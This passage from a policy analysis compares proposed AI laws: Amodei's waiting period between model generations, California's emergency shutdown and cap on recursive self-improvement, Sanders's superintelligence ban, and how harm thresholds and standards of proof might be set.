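Someone would still have to prove that a model was "significantly more capable". A developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counted as significant. To prevent this, the law could compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait, so that small improvements would add up. The law would also need a measure of capability that keeps working as models get better, and Anthropic has already found that its most concrete tests have stopped working.

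The wait may also be too short to achieve its purpose. Amodei describes it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with a recent model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's current 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. The effect is small because researchers keep working during the wait with their best existing AI, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The result depends on a single model of a process nobody has seen, but this reason is simple and would apply in most other models.

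Häggström makes a cruder calculation about the 14-day version. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and dangerous capability levels. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days at most. Six 90-day waits would total almost a year and a half, but only if research stopped completely during each one, which the proposal does not require. The Straits Times (2026) reports that Anthropic's wait could become longer over time.

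These criticisms matter less if the purpose is to inspect each model rather than to slow the whole field, because two or three months might be enough for evaluators to find a serious fault. But the wait ends on schedule whatever they find, so the law also needs a way to extend it. Amodei's other proposals partly provide one. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter summary of the essay, government testers or licensed outsiders could block both releases and internal training. Developers also could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match.

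That last condition would put much of the burden of proof on developers, and it does not mention imminence. It differs considerably from the October draft, although Amodei says Anthropic was developing his ideas about pace separately at the time and had not yet turned them into legislation. The proposal does not yet specify how much safety is enough for a given level of capability, and most of the arguments about evidence will return over that question.

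### Shutdowns, caps and bans

California may move before Congress. In November Governor Newsom released recommendations, made with advice from four outside experts, for strengthening the state's law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout training and use, a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

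The shutdown proposal, which LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) calls a kill switch, would require developers to build and verify a way of shutting their models down, and would let the state order them to use it. The technical duty can apply without evidence of danger, as a rule requiring fire exits in factories does. The power to order a shutdown needs a trigger, and the only one in the governor's summary is the word "emergency". If the legislature leaves that word undefined, officials could apply any of the three rules, and a court would have little basis for limiting their choice.

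The cap on recursive self-improvement resembles the waiting period because it could apply to everyone without proof of a fault. Its trigger depends heavily on how recursive self-improvement is defined. The governor's office describes it as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Anthropic's 26% figure covers work that AI systems completed under high-level human supervision, so none of that work would clearly qualify. A company could stay below almost any cap by having a person approve each major step. A limit on the share of research that AI does, or on how quickly one generation of models may build the next, would be harder to avoid.

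Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the harshest measure, a ban on superintelligence. TechSpot reports that developers who ignored the rules could face 20 years in prison. As with the waiting period, the legislature would judge the danger in advance, and prosecutors would not have to show that a particular system threatened anyone. They would still have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the developer had broken the ban, which would be difficult unless the law specified which systems count as superintelligent and how to identify one before it was finished. A vague definition could make the ban unenforceable or a threat to ordinary research.

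The November elections changed the prospects of all these proposals. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have called for AI legislation. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may be unreceptive.

### Thresholds of harm are not a weighing of stakes

The table compares the harshest measure that each instrument contains.

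| Instrument | Harshest measure | Harm required | Evidence required | Who decides | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Recall of a model | Not specified for a recall | "Necessary and appropriate" | Commission, then EU courts | Evidence rule, with a floor from case law at the top |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Fines for failing to report or disclose | None for a fine | Proof of the violation | State authorities and courts | Standing duties on the lowest rung |
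| Anthropic's June framework | Ban on new releases, limits on existing models | Significant risk of catastrophe, or none if the violation is procedural | One of four listed violations | Agency, with court approval as an option | Evidence rule |
| Anthropic's October draft | Block on release or use | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Foreseeable and imminent risk | Federal judge | Evidence rule with a time limit |
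| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days out of AI research | None for the particular model | A significant gain in capability | Legislature, in advance | Stakes rule applied once |
| California's recommendations | Emergency shutdown | An "emergency" | Not yet specified | State | Undecided |
| Sanders's ban | Prohibition, with prison for violators | None for the particular system | Proof that the developer broke the ban | Congress in advance, then criminal courts | Stakes rule applied once |

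The figures of 50 people and $1 billion only set a minimum, and the size of a danger above that minimum makes no further difference. Under the October draft, the government would need the same evidence to block a model that threatened $2 billion of damage as one that threatened everybody on Earth. Mowshowitz describes the figures as a compromise between people who wanted lower thresholds and an industry that wanted higher ones.

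A law with one threshold and one standard of proof will be too harsh for some dangers just above the threshold and too lenient for the largest ones. Using the costs in the invented ladder, an audit was worth ordering against a $1 billion harm if the probability was above 10%, but a waiting period or a halt would have cost more than it saved even if the harm was certain. Against a $10 trillion harm, a halt was better than doing nothing at a probability below 1%.

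A legislature could come closer to the combined rule by dividing harms into bands. It might allow a halt when a harm of $300 billion to $1 trillion is at least 50% likely, or when a larger harm is at least 20% likely. With the invented costs, a halt becomes better than a waiting period at a probability of about 53% for a $300 billion harm and 16% for a $1 trillion harm, so these standards would be roughly right at the bottom of each band. Officials would still have a reason to push an estimate over $1 trillion, but they would gain nothing by raising it from $2 trillion to $200 trillion. A court would only have to decide which band the harm belonged in.
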